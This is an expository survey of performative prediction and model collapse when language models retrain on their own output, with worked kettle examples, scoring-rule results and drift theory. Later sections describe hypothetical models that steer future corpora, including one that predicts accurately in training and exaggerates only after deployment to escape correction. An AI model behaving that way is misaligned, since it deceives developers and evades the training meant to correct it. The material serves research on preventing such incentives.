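*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats the language model loop as a case of performative prediction and assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data. Each new model then exactly reproduces the distribution of its corpus. Suppose the latest model writes a fraction α of the next corpus at temperature 1, and people write the rest. If p is the current model's distribution, the next model's is

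p_next = (1 − α)P + αp

Subtracting P from both sides gives

p_next − P = α(p − P)

Each retraining therefore multiplies the error by α. In the example below, people write "stove" after "She put the kettle on the" 70% of the time, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.9.

| Probability of "stove" | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
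| After one retraining | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| After two | 0.750 | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| After three | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.900 |

For any α below 1, the models converge to P, but slowly when the synthetic share is high. Reducing the error to a tenth takes between three and four generations at α = 0.5, about 22 at 0.9 and about 229 at 0.99. At α = 1, every distribution is a fixed point, so the original model's errors persist.

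Log-loss can rise while this happens. With α = 0.5, the lowest loss any model can reach on the three successive corpora is 0.500, 0.562 and 0.588, approaching the human text's 0.611. If the original model had instead given "stove" a probability of 0.5, these values would have fallen from 0.673 to 0.647 and 0.631, toward the same limit. Whether the loss rises or falls depends only on the original model's error.

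The equation also holds in each context separately, with α equal to the machine-written share of that context's occurrences. Suppose models write half the corpus and use a certain phrase nine times as often as people do. They then supply 90% of the phrase's occurrences, so errors in the words that follow it shrink by only 10% per generation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that the frequencies of contexts can change from round to round without affecting the result, as long as every relevant context remains in the corpus.

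### Where lower temperatures lead

The loop no longer settles at P if the published text is sampled below temperature 1. For a corpus made entirely of such text, *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) describes retraining as a sharpening map whose fixed points are deterministic, with only one possible continuation in each state. At temperature 0.5, the model's probability for "stove" starts at the human value of 0.7 and rises to 0.845, 0.967 and 0.999 over three generations.

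Human text in each corpus prevents this extreme but does not bring the model back to P. If people write half of each corpus and the models' half is sampled at temperature 0.5, the probability of "stove" rises from 0.7 to 0.772, 0.810 and 0.824 in successive rounds, and settles near 0.83. At this stable point, the lowest possible log-loss on the corpus is about 0.456, against 0.611 for human text. The corpus remains more predictable than human text, although every training run only matched its own corpus.

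A larger synthetic share can make the outcome depend on the original model. At α = 0.8 and the same temperature, the probability of "stove" has two stable values, about 0.94 and 0.17. If the original model gave "stove" a probability below about 0.43, the loop settles at the lower value, and the model usually continues with "table", even though people write "table" only 30% of the time.

### From parameters to predictions

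The calculations above assume that training finds exactly the right probabilities. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not require this, but it does require a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. The parameters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the network always returns 0. If returning the input gives the lowest loss, the loss has two lowest points with a higher one between them, so it cannot be bowl-shaped. Large networks have the same problem, because swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

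Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of influence. The two settings of the tiny network are far apart but would have the same effect on the world. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on a model's predictions. They assume that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction, with curvature of at least γ, and that its gradient with respect to the prediction is no larger than M. Most common losses are convex in the prediction even when they are not convex in the parameters.

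Their sensitivity constant, ε, compares the change in the data with the average squared difference between two models' predictions. They measure the change in the data with the *χ² divergence*, which squares the difference between two distributions at each point, divides by one of them and adds up the results. Another constant, C, limits how much a difference between predictions can shrink when it is averaged over the data a model induces instead of the original data. Retraining then multiplies the distance between predictions by at most √(Cε)·M/γ, and it converges to a unique set of stable predictions if this factor is below 1. They show that the stricter measure of the data is necessary by constructing a case where the guarantee fails with earth mover's distance and retraining alternates between two models forever.

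The corrected version of *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* limits this result to convex classes of functions, in which averaging the outputs of any two models gives another model in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class. For them, the paper proves a weaker result that covers only squared error. If the class can approximate the required predictions to within an error κ, and the factor 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, retraining brings the model's predictions to within a distance proportional to κ of the stable ones.

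Mofakhami and colleagues tested a small two-layer network on credit data, in a simulation where applicants who risked rejection changed some of their details. Retraining converged at the two weaker levels of influence, as the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not cover the two stronger levels they tried.

Even this version doesn't fit log-loss well. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, whose size grows without limit as p approaches 0. Keeping every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 limits it and gives M = 100. For the kettle example with α = 0.5, the theorem's factor is then about 135, far above the limit of 1, while the actual factor is 0.5. With three or more tokens, the log-loss on an observed token also has no curvature in directions that shift probability among the other tokens, because it depends only on the observed token's probability. Failing the theorem's condition is therefore very weak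 evidence that a text loop will not settle.

### Models that cannot represent human text

Real models do not represent P exactly. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, the model in the available class with the lowest loss on human text is still a fixed point, whatever the mix of human and synthetic data. By definition, no other model in the class has a lower loss on the human text. No model has a lower loss on the synthetic text, because the best model generated it at temperature 1, so that model's probabilities match the text's frequencies. The best model therefore has the lowest loss on the mixture.

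The corpus settles at a different point. Suppose people write "stove" 70% of the time after a sentence about a kettle and 10% of the time after one about a cup, and the two sentences are equally common. A model that cannot distinguish the sentences must give "stove" the same probability after both, and the best value is 0.4. At α = 0.5, retraining settles on this model and a corpus in which "stove" follows the kettle sentence 55% of the time and the cup sentence 25% of the time.

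A later, more capable model would learn 0.55 and 0.25 from this corpus instead of the human 0.7 and 0.1. Its lowest possible loss would be 0.625, compared with 0.468 on human text. In this example, the loop has made text less predictable to a model that can tell the contexts apart, because the weaker model's output weakens a distinction that people make. Restoring the distinction would take further generations of the better model.

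A limited class of models can also have several stable points. Suppose developers can choose only between a model that gives "stove" a probability of 0.5 and one that gives it 0.9. On human text, where "stove" has a frequency of 0.7, the first model has a loss of 0.693 and the second 0.765, so the first is better. But if the second is already in use and generates half the next corpus, "stove" has a frequency of 0.8 in that corpus. The second model's loss is then 0.545, while the first's is still 0.693, so retraining keeps the second. The first model is also stable if it is the one in use.

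In this example, the model that matches human text less closely has the lower loss on its own corpus, but retraining keeps whichever model developers deployed first. When the synthetic share is below about 16%, only the model that matches human text more closely is stable, and retraining leads to it from either starting model. Neural networks can have many local optima, so the result of retraining larger models could also depend on which model was deployed first.

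### Stability near the best model

Bertrand and colleagues study the practical case in which each round continues training from the previous parameters and stops at a nearby optimum. They write the amount of synthetic data as λ, the ratio of synthetic to human data, which corresponds to a synthetic share α of λ/(1 + λ). With unlimited data, they prove that retraining converges to the best model in the class if it starts close enough and

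λ(1 + Lw/a) < 1/2

w is the earth mover's distance between the best model and the real data, a is the curvature of the loss at the best model, and L limits how much that curvature varies from one data point to another. If the best model is perfect, w is zero and the condition becomes λ < 1/2, meaning less than one third of the training data is synthetic. The paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1, but the theorem's convergence rate falls below 1 only when the left side of the condition is less than 1/2.

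The condition is sufficient, and Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like it is necessary. For a perfect learner, it is stricter than it needs to be, since the mixture equation converges for every α below 1. In a model with one parameter, one can also differentiate the retraining rule directly. Close to the best model, each round multiplies the error by

λb/(a + λb)

where b is the curvature of the loss on the model's own text. This is below 1 for every finite λ. When the two curvatures are equal, it equals α, as before. If the model's own text produces a sharper curve, correction is slower. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data and b four times as large as a, each round leaves 80% of the error instead of 50%. A poor fit to human text can therefore slow convergence near the best model without preventing it.

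Bertrand and colleagues tested image generators, not language models. They used two collections of real images, one of 50,000 small photographs and one of 70,000 faces. They kept all the real images at every round and added different amounts of each generator's output. All the models deteriorated when trained only on their own images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, remained stable on the photographs even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On the faces, the same type of model was stable only with λ below about 0.5.

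That figure matches the theorem's limit for a perfect model with unlimited data, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the experiment had neither. Finite samples add random errors at every generation. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, the parameters are likely to stay near those of the best model despite these errors.

### Retraining on older datasets

The mixture equation includes machine text only from the latest model, but developers who accumulate data also train on text from older models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) studies retraining on a weighted mix of the datasets induced by earlier models, with weights that add up to 1. The paper calls these methods *affine risk minimizers*.

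Using old datasets can change whether the loop reaches a stable point and how quickly, but it does not change which points are stable. Once the model has stopped changing, every dataset in the mix has the same distribution, so the mix has that distribution too.

Khorsandi and colleagues obtain a convergence factor of √ε·M/γ for training on the latest dataset alone, under slightly different assumptions from those of Mofakhami and colleagues. They also construct problems on which training converges no faster than this factor allows, and some on which it does not converge at all when the factor exceeds 1. For a closely related class of problems, they prove that training on the average of the last two datasets converges for factors up to 2/√3, or about 1.155. Other mixes may do better, but under the original assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of the datasets can guarantee a factor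 below half of εβ/γ.

They also ran a credit-scoring simulation like that of Mofakhami and colleagues and measured how much each deployment changed the model's loss. Averaging two datasets instead of using one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds. Averaging more datasets reduced it further, but each additional dataset helped less, while the time and memory needed for each round grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

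Averaging helps most clearly when retraining overshoots. Suppose each round reverses the error without shrinking it, so the errors are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and so on. If after two rounds developers start averaging the last two datasets, the next errors are 0, 0.1 and −0.05, and the loop converges.

The idealized text loop does not overshoot, so averaging corpora slows the correction. With α = 0.5 and an original error of 0.2, training on the latest corpus alone leaves an error of 0.025 after three rounds. Averaging the last two corpora from the second round onward leaves 0.044, because the older model's text brings back errors that its successor had partly corrected. This applies to corpora that earlier models have influenced, but an archive of purely human text lowers α and speeds up the correction.

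## Whether log-loss rewards a model for making the corpus easier to predict

In the coin example, the model with the lowest performative risk exaggerated the chance of heads, and retraining would have removed the exaggeration. Similarly, a language model can sometimes lower its log-loss on the next corpus by making overconfident predictions, because its published text then becomes more predictable. Log-loss can therefore reward a model for making text easier to predict. Ordinary training does not optimize for this reward, but developers could let it influence their models through how they select, update or use them.

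### Two terms in the gradient

Because a model's parameters determine both its predictions and the text it publishes, the gradient of its performative risk has two terms:

∇PR(θ) = average of ∇loss(x; θ) + average of loss(x; θ) × ∇log D(x; θ)

Both averages are over texts x in the induced corpus, and D(x; θ) is the probability of x in that corpus. The first term measures how the loss would change if only the predictions changed, and the second measures how it would change if only the corpus changed. A step that lowers the loss through the second term shifts the corpus toward text that the model already predicts well.

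A training program computes only the first term, because developers finish collecting the corpus before training starts. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes this omission as a *stop-gradient*, a programming term for an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same corpus with the same random seed, and only one later publishes the model's output. Both runs produce identical parameters, because the publication came too late to affect either run.

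The kettle example shows the effect of the missing term. People write "stove" 70% of the time, and a model writes half of the next corpus at temperature 1. If the model assigns "stove" probability p, the word's frequency in that corpus is 0.35 + 0.5p. The table splits the slope of the performative risk with respect to p into its two terms. A negative slope means raising p would lower the loss.

| Probability of "stove" | Frequency in the induced corpus | Slope from fitting the corpus | Slope from changing the corpus | Loss |
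|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.42 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.31 | −0.69 | 0.570 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | +1.11 | −1.10 | 0.545 |
| 0.95 | 0.825 | +2.63 | −1.47 | 0.567 |

Retraining settles at a probability of 0.70 for "stove", where the first slope is zero. The performatively optimal model gives "stove" a probability of about 0.90, where the two slopes cancel. Its corpus has an entropy of 0.500, which is 0.111 lower than that of human text, but the model's overconfidence offsets 0.044 of that reduction.

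Retraining would bring this model's probability of "stove" back toward 0.70, through the same steps as in the earlier three-generation example.

How large the reward is depends on how much of the corpus the model writes. If it wrote a tenth and people wrote the rest, the optimal probability would be about 0.72, and the loss would be only 0.001 lower than at 0.70. If it wrote everything, its performative risk would equal its own entropy, and a model that always wrote the same word would have a loss of zero. Even then, retraining with unlimited data would not change the model.

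### Looking ahead within a document

Language models prepare for later tokens, which is easy to confuse with making those tokens easier to predict. *Transformers*, the networks behind nearly all large language models, reuse calculations from earlier positions when they predict later tokens. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training therefore adjusts the earlier calculations to help with the whole sequence, and may reduce accuracy on the next token to improve it on later ones.

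The tokens still come from the corpus. A comment on the post gives an example. Suppose a text continues with either 0 or 1. Another 0 always follows the 0, but what follows the 1 is hard to predict. The second prediction would be easier if the first token were always 0. But during training, the model makes the second prediction after seeing the actual first token, whatever probability it gave that token. Giving 0 too high a probability would only increase the loss on the first token.

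*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this kind of training *consequence-blind*, but adds that the reasoning partly breaks down when models train on model-written text, with unclear effects. The two-term gradient partly resolves this uncertainty. Although such a corpus depends on earlier models, it is fixed during each run, so the gradient's second term is still missing.

### Other scoring rules

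A different loss function would not remove the reward for making the corpus easier to predict. A *scoring rule* scores a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities earn the highest expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The negative of log-loss and the quadratic score, which is based on squared error, are both strictly proper.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect the outcome. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches the probabilities that result from making it, as 0.70 does in the kettle example. For any strictly proper scoring rule, and any forecast that rules nothing out, they construct a case in which that forecast is the only fixed point but another forecast has a higher expected score. They also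 prove that if the outcome depends on the forecast in a smooth but randomly chosen way, then with probability 1 no forecast that rules nothing out is both optimal and a fixed point.

A very small exaggeration adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because the forecast at a fixed point is already as accurate as possible and the penalty's slope there is zero. The exaggeration also moves the outcome's probability, which usually changes the best achievable score at a nonzero rate. The two effects balance only by coincidence. In the kettle example, they would balance at the fixed point if people wrote "stove" exactly half the time, because entropy peaks there.

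Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how inaccurate an optimal forecast can be. The distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities is at most

influence × slope / curvature

Influence is how fast the outcome's probabilities change as the forecast changes. Slope is how fast the expected score of an accurate forecast changes with those probabilities, and curvature is how fast the slope changes. For log-loss with two outcomes, the slope at a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.90, the slope is 2.20 and the curvature is 11.1. With an influence of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 × 2.20 / 11.1, or about 0.10, which equals the gap between the model's 0.90 and the corpus's 0.80.

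The quadratic score gives a worse result in this example. The optimal model would assign "stove" a probability of 1, although the word would make up only 85% of the occurrences in the resulting corpus.

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the same relationship between forecast and outcome as in the text loop. Their limits on forecast error were tight, in the worst case over fixed points, for influences up to 0.5. They then tried five outcomes with the quadratic score and 948 randomly generated relationships. The optimal forecasts differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.100, about the same as being seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. These errors were usually far below the limit based on influence alone.

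When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. However, its penalties must then vary enormously across the range of probabilities, so a model might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, as when a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

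Changing the training procedure works better than changing the score. Repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent both treat the outcome's probabilities as fixed when choosing each forecast, so they lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The starting point determines which fixed point they reach, and neither procedure compares fixed points by score.

Even so, the process can end at a more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose published probability of a bank run affects whether depositors withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10% and any above 60% to 90%. The log-loss is 0.325 at both of these points and 0.673 at 60%, but retraining leads away from 60% because depositors amplify any small departure from it, not because the loss is higher there.

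### Selecting models by their later loss

Developers can follow the second term without computing a gradient if they choose among models by their loss on later text. Suppose one candidate gives "stove" a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.90, and each writes half of a separate corpus. Their losses on that later text are 0.611 and 0.545, so developers would choose the overconfident candidate.

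The result reverses if the two candidates share a corpus and each writes a quarter of it. "Stove" then has a frequency of 75%, and the losses are 0.569 for the first candidate and 0.655 for the second. The more predictable text helps both candidates equally, but each is penalized for its own inaccuracy. The shared-corpus case is closer to reality because competing companies' models share the public web. Oesterheld and colleagues find the same effect in a model of a prediction market, where forecasts are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

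Ordinary validation does not cause the problem either. Developers usually compare versions of a model on text held out from a corpus already collected, so no version has influenced that text differently from the others. The risk arises if a company tests each model on text written after that model's release and keeps the methods that produced the lowest loss.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested selection of this kind on much simpler learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the learning algorithm itself causes. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn that behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss stays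 the same.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the current expected loss, but makes the next step easier by reducing the variance of the other to zero. Plain gradient descent kept the prediction near zero and almost never exploited the effect.

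Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Although the loss function was unchanged, large populations often learned to make the high prediction. Each learner had its own environment, so a learner that made its own next target easier ranked higher when the program compared losses.

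The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The training method optimizes only the current reward, so it should teach the learner to defect. Ordinary training did so, but population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections.

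One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learner's updates. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based selection with a method that adjusts the parameters to raise total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so this explanation is incomplete. The learner's last action usually resembles its current one, so cooperators tend to be benefiting from their own earlier cooperation when they are compared.

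That correlation can have an effect even without selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, although it was set up to maximize only immediate rewards. It could not observe its previous action, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating now included some of the benefit of having cooperated before. Pretraining does not estimate the value of predictions from experience, because the corpus supplies the correct next token every time, so the result is more relevant to later training stages that use rewards.

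The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The recommender was a small network, and population-based training used 20 copies of it, with selection every ten steps. Across 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. A single type of user usually dominated within a few hundred steps. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training caused less change below 60% accuracy and more above it.

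A remedy called *context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any benefit from its changes goes to another learner. In both simple tests, this brought the behavior close to its level under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. Models that share the web resemble swapped learners because they all train on text that their competitors have influenced, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison.

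These experiments show that selection can reveal the incentive, but they give little evidence of how strong it would be for language models. The simulations applied selection many times quickly, while each generation of language models takes months, and developers choose models for many reasons besides log-loss. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models.

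### Training on live data

Continuous training on new data might seem to bring back the second term, because the model's output can affect the data it sees later in the same run. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post marked as brainstorming, Byrnes describes a model that fills in the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___". The developers immediately train it on articles about whichever material it names. Byrnes argues that if articles about pyrite are confusing and those about hematite are clear, the model might favor hematite because the text it trains on next would make more sense.

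A commenter, interstice, replied that gradient descent does not favor predictions that make later text easier to predict. If a model predicts "potato" and the text contains "corn", the update raises the probability of "corn" in that context, regardless of whether "potato" would have led to easier text later. If the model's probabilities are consistent, pyrite also isn't penalized just because the articles about it are hard to predict. If pyrite has a probability of 0.6 and 500 equally likely articles could follow it, the probability of pyrite followed by any particular article is 0.0012, but these probabilities add up to 0.6.

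Byrnes accepted this point about consistent probabilities but argued that the problem could still occur. A model may rely on approximate rules for deciding which longer story a text belongs to. If it learns that an answer it considers likely would lead to text it considers unlikely, it should raise the probability of the later text, but it might instead lower the probability of the answer. The preference for text that is easier to predict would then be a reasoning error that the gradient had not rewarded.

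A system that searches for the single most likely continuation would make a similar choice without any such error. If hematite has a probability of 0.4 and only one article can follow it, the whole continuation also has a probability of 0.4, far above any that begins with pyrite. The system would choose hematite even though pyrite is the more likely answer. Sampling at temperature 1 avoids this, so the preference comes from how the system generates text, not from the loss.

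For training itself, the kettle example supports interstice. If a model updates continuously on a stream of text that is half its own, the average step moves an overconfident prediction toward the frequency in the stream. Both approach 0.70, as they do under repeated retraining. Krueger and colleagues also trained learners in environments that reacted to them, and plain gradient descent did not exploit the reaction.

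To reward a model for making the corpus easier to predict, developers would have to add a signal from later loss. For instance, they could train a model on its own published texts, giving less weight to texts on which it has higher loss. The average update would then follow the second term, because a weighted update raises the average weight of the model's output. Filters that favor predictable text are a cruder form of this weighting.

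### Models that anticipate their own influence

Training might produce a model that steers even if it never rewards steering. The main analysis in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes a predictor that makes each prediction as accurate as possible and does not choose early outputs to make later ones easier. But the paper also lists other things a pretrained model might be, including an agent that tries to maximize its long-run predictive accuracy. The two could make identical predictions on the training corpus, in which case log-loss would not distinguish them.

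Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways steering could arise without a gradient that passes through outcomes. A model might search over possible predictions and choose those with the best expected score. Selection might favor steering, as in population-based training or economic competition. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it recognizes that its predictions can affect events. Developers might also build powerful models by methods other than gradient descent.

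If a model steers by exaggerating its predictions during training, the exaggeration raises its loss on the fixed corpus, and the gradient would correct it. A model that predicted accurately during training and exaggerated only after deployment would avoid this correction. Training would have neither rewarded nor removed the exaggeration.

The next generation would not necessarily inherit the behavior. A successor trained from scratch on a corpus with 80% "stove" learns to give the word a probability of 0.80, but it need not learn why the earlier model exaggerated. The behavior could persist more easily if developers continued training the earlier model's parameters, because training that only corrects predictions on a fixed corpus might leave the behavior intact. Steering the corpus over many generations would therefore require either continued training of the same parameters or successors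 that developed the same behavior independently.

In a more speculative argument, the planner is a series of models and the web is its memory. Later models train on news and discussion about earlier ones. They may learn to identify the series they belong to and predict its future, such as widespread use by 2030. They include these predictions in answers to users, people publish the answers, and the next model trains on them. If developers retrain every year, the series could respond to events about as quickly as many governments and large organizations do.

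This would require only that expectations persist and influence people, so it is not evidence that log-loss rewards predictability. Log-loss would preserve an expectation of chaos as readily as one of order if either appeared in the corpus. When people's writing is unaffected, human text shrinks a model's errors each generation, so an unfounded expectation could last only if people acted on it or began to repeat it in their own writing. Removing all text about AI from the training data would weaken this effect but would also remove knowledge that developers want models to have, including research on AI safety.

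### Designs that remove the incentive

Hudson uses competition to remove the benefit of steering. In his setting, a person asks a forecaster what each of two actions would lead to, then chooses one. The outcome the person wants has a probability of 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. If the forecaster is honest, the person chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected log-loss is 0.693. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first action and is honest about the second, the person chooses the second. The forecaster's expected loss then falls to 0.562, because the outcome of the second action is easier to predict.

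Suppose two forecasters now compete, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If both predict the second action accurately, neither gains by steering the person toward it, because the more predictable outcome improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that if the person judges each action by its most favorable forecast, then in every equilibrium the person takes the action they prefer and the forecasts about it are honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, models trained with this competitive score did not learn to steer, and training with it also removed steering that models had learned earlier.

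*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a training procedure meant to prevent steering. It calls a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Under the proposed *consequence-invariant* training, every update depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing the data. Developers may not use the effects of deployment to train the current model or choose among its checkpoints, but they may record those effects as observations in a larger dataset for a later model.

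This rule allows the first term of the two-term gradient, but forbids both computing the second term directly and selecting models in a way that follows it. The rule does not stop the corpus from changing between generations, so repeated retraining could still reach a corpus that differs from P. It is also hard to follow in practice. If a company keeps a training method because its last model did well on fresh text, the effects of deployment influence which future models it chooses, even if every training run uses a fixed dataset.

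The proposal also covers forecasts that affect their own outcomes. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system released each possible answer, and separate code chooses which answer to release, using criteria that people can inspect. If several answers would come true once released, that code chooses among them, so the predictor's training does not have to favor one.

Bengio and colleagues argue that accidental steering would usually require many coordinated errors to cause serious harm. At each level of training loss, they consider the fraction of possible predictors that would be dangerous. They prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest such fraction multiplied by a factor for how much training might concentrate on dangerous predictors. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small. They argue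 that both are small because coordinated errors are rare and no training signal favors them, but they do not measure either number in a working system. They also leave the algorithm for preparing the dataset to future work.

### Why loss can fall without steering

If machine-written text is easier to predict than human text, a growing synthetic share can lower the average loss on successive crawls. Suppose a model has a log-loss of 3.0 per token on human text and 2.5 on machine text. If the synthetic share rises from 10% to 30%, the average falls from 2.95 to 2.85, although neither kind of text has become easier to predict. Measuring the loss on human and machine text separately would show that the drop came from the change in mix.

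Machine text can also become more predictable even when nothing rewards predictability, as when users run an accurate model at a low temperature. People can have the same effect by following a model's predictions. If someone regularly asks a model what they will do next and tends to follow the answer when it is easy to carry out, their behavior becomes more regular and later models predict it better. This can happen even if each model is simply fitting its data.

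Overconfidence about the corpus a model induces would be a more specific sign of steering. In the two-term example, the optimal model gives "stove" a probability of 0.90, but the word's frequency in the corpus the model induces is 0.80. Once ordinary retraining settles, the probability and the frequency are equal. Overconfidence can have other causes, such as errors from an earlier generation, but those errors should shrink with retraining if users sample at temperature 1.

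Researchers could design a stronger test based on Krueger and colleagues' comparison of training with and without population-based training. They would run two sets of text loops with the same synthetic share, sampling temperature and starting models, and give each model its own corpus. In one set, they would keep the models with the lowest loss on later text, and in the other they would keep models at random. If models in the first set became more overconfident about the text they induced than models in the second, selection by later loss would be the likely cause. If loss fell in both sets, selection would not be needed to explain the fall.

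## Why rare text disappears when each generation trains on a finite sample

Drift can make text more predictable even without any reward, because every finite sample misses some of the text its source could have produced. If the next model trains only on that sample, nothing restores the missing text. The effect is clearest under full replacement, where each generation trains only on the latest model's output.

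### One word in one batch

Suppose a model uses a word with frequency p and writes a batch of M tokens, each drawn independently. The word's expected frequency in the batch is still p, but the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)^M. If p is 1/10,000 and M is 10,000, the word occurs once per batch on average, but 37% of batches do not contain it. In the other 63%, it occurs 1.58 times on average, which keeps the overall average at one.

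A later batch can reverse a chance increase or decrease in a word's frequency, but not the word's disappearance. A model that learns a batch's frequencies exactly gives any absent word a probability of zero and never writes it again.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that under full replacement this process is exactly *Wright-Fisher drift*, a standard model in population genetics. In that model, each generation of a fixed-size population draws its genes at random from the generation before. A rare gene variant can die out by chance even if it does its carriers no harm. Similarly, if a word's current frequency is p, its frequency in the next generation has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/M. If developers replace only half the corpus, the variance is a quarter as large.

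Sampling noise is far larger for rare words, relative to their frequency. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the typical relative shift is about 4% for a word with a frequency of 5%, compared with 100% for a word with a frequency of 1/10,000.

Phrases are rarer than the words in them, so they tend to disappear first. If a word occurs 1,000 times in an average batch and a phrase containing it occurs twice, the phrase has a 14% chance of being absent from a given batch, while the word is practically certain to appear. Riis illustrates this with a *trigram model*, which predicts each word from the two before it by counting three-word sequences. He fitted the model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then replaced the corpus with 120,000 model-generated tokens in each of ten generations. As rare contexts vanished, the model had to predict from shorter ones, and its prose became more generic.

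A word can be lost permanently only if the model can assign it a probability of exactly zero. Neural language models usually assign probabilities above zero, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Why language models collapse when trained on recursively generated text*. A missing word can therefore return, but its new probability depends on how the network generalizes from other text, because the corpus no longer contains evidence of how often people used the word.

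### How long words and alternatives last

A word's chance of surviving depends mainly on how often it occurred in the original corpus. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word with λ original occurrences survives k generations of replacement with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A sharper formula in the paper replaces 1/k with the number reached by starting at 1 and applying 1 − e^(−x) k − 1 times. For rare words in large batches, this formula is nearly exact and gives the survival probabilities below.

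| Original occurrences | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

A word that occurred 1,000 times would have a 50% chance of lasting about 2,900 generations. Since a generation of language models takes months, drift alone is mainly a risk to text that appears only a few times in a corpus. That still includes many names, technical details and unusual phrases.

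Suresh and colleagues tested their formula on WikiText-2, a text collection often used to test language models. They fitted count-based models with contexts of different lengths and sampled a million tokens in each generation. The formula closely predicted how much of the vocabulary survived, even for models with longer contexts than the theory covers.

Alternative next tokens within a single context disappear in the same way. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a model that estimates the next-token frequencies in a context from n examples of it. They measure variety by the chance that two tokens drawn in the context differ, and prove that the average of this chance is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/n each generation.

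In the kettle example, where people write "stove" 70% of the time and "table" 30%, that chance starts at 0.42. With 100 examples per generation, it averages 0.154 after 100 generations. With only five examples, it averages 0.045 after ten generations.

Eventually only one word is left, which Seddik and colleagues call *total collapse*. They prove that with 100 examples per generation, this takes between 84 and about 4,160 generations on average. Their simulations suggest that the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples per generation, so the true average is probably closer to the lower limit.

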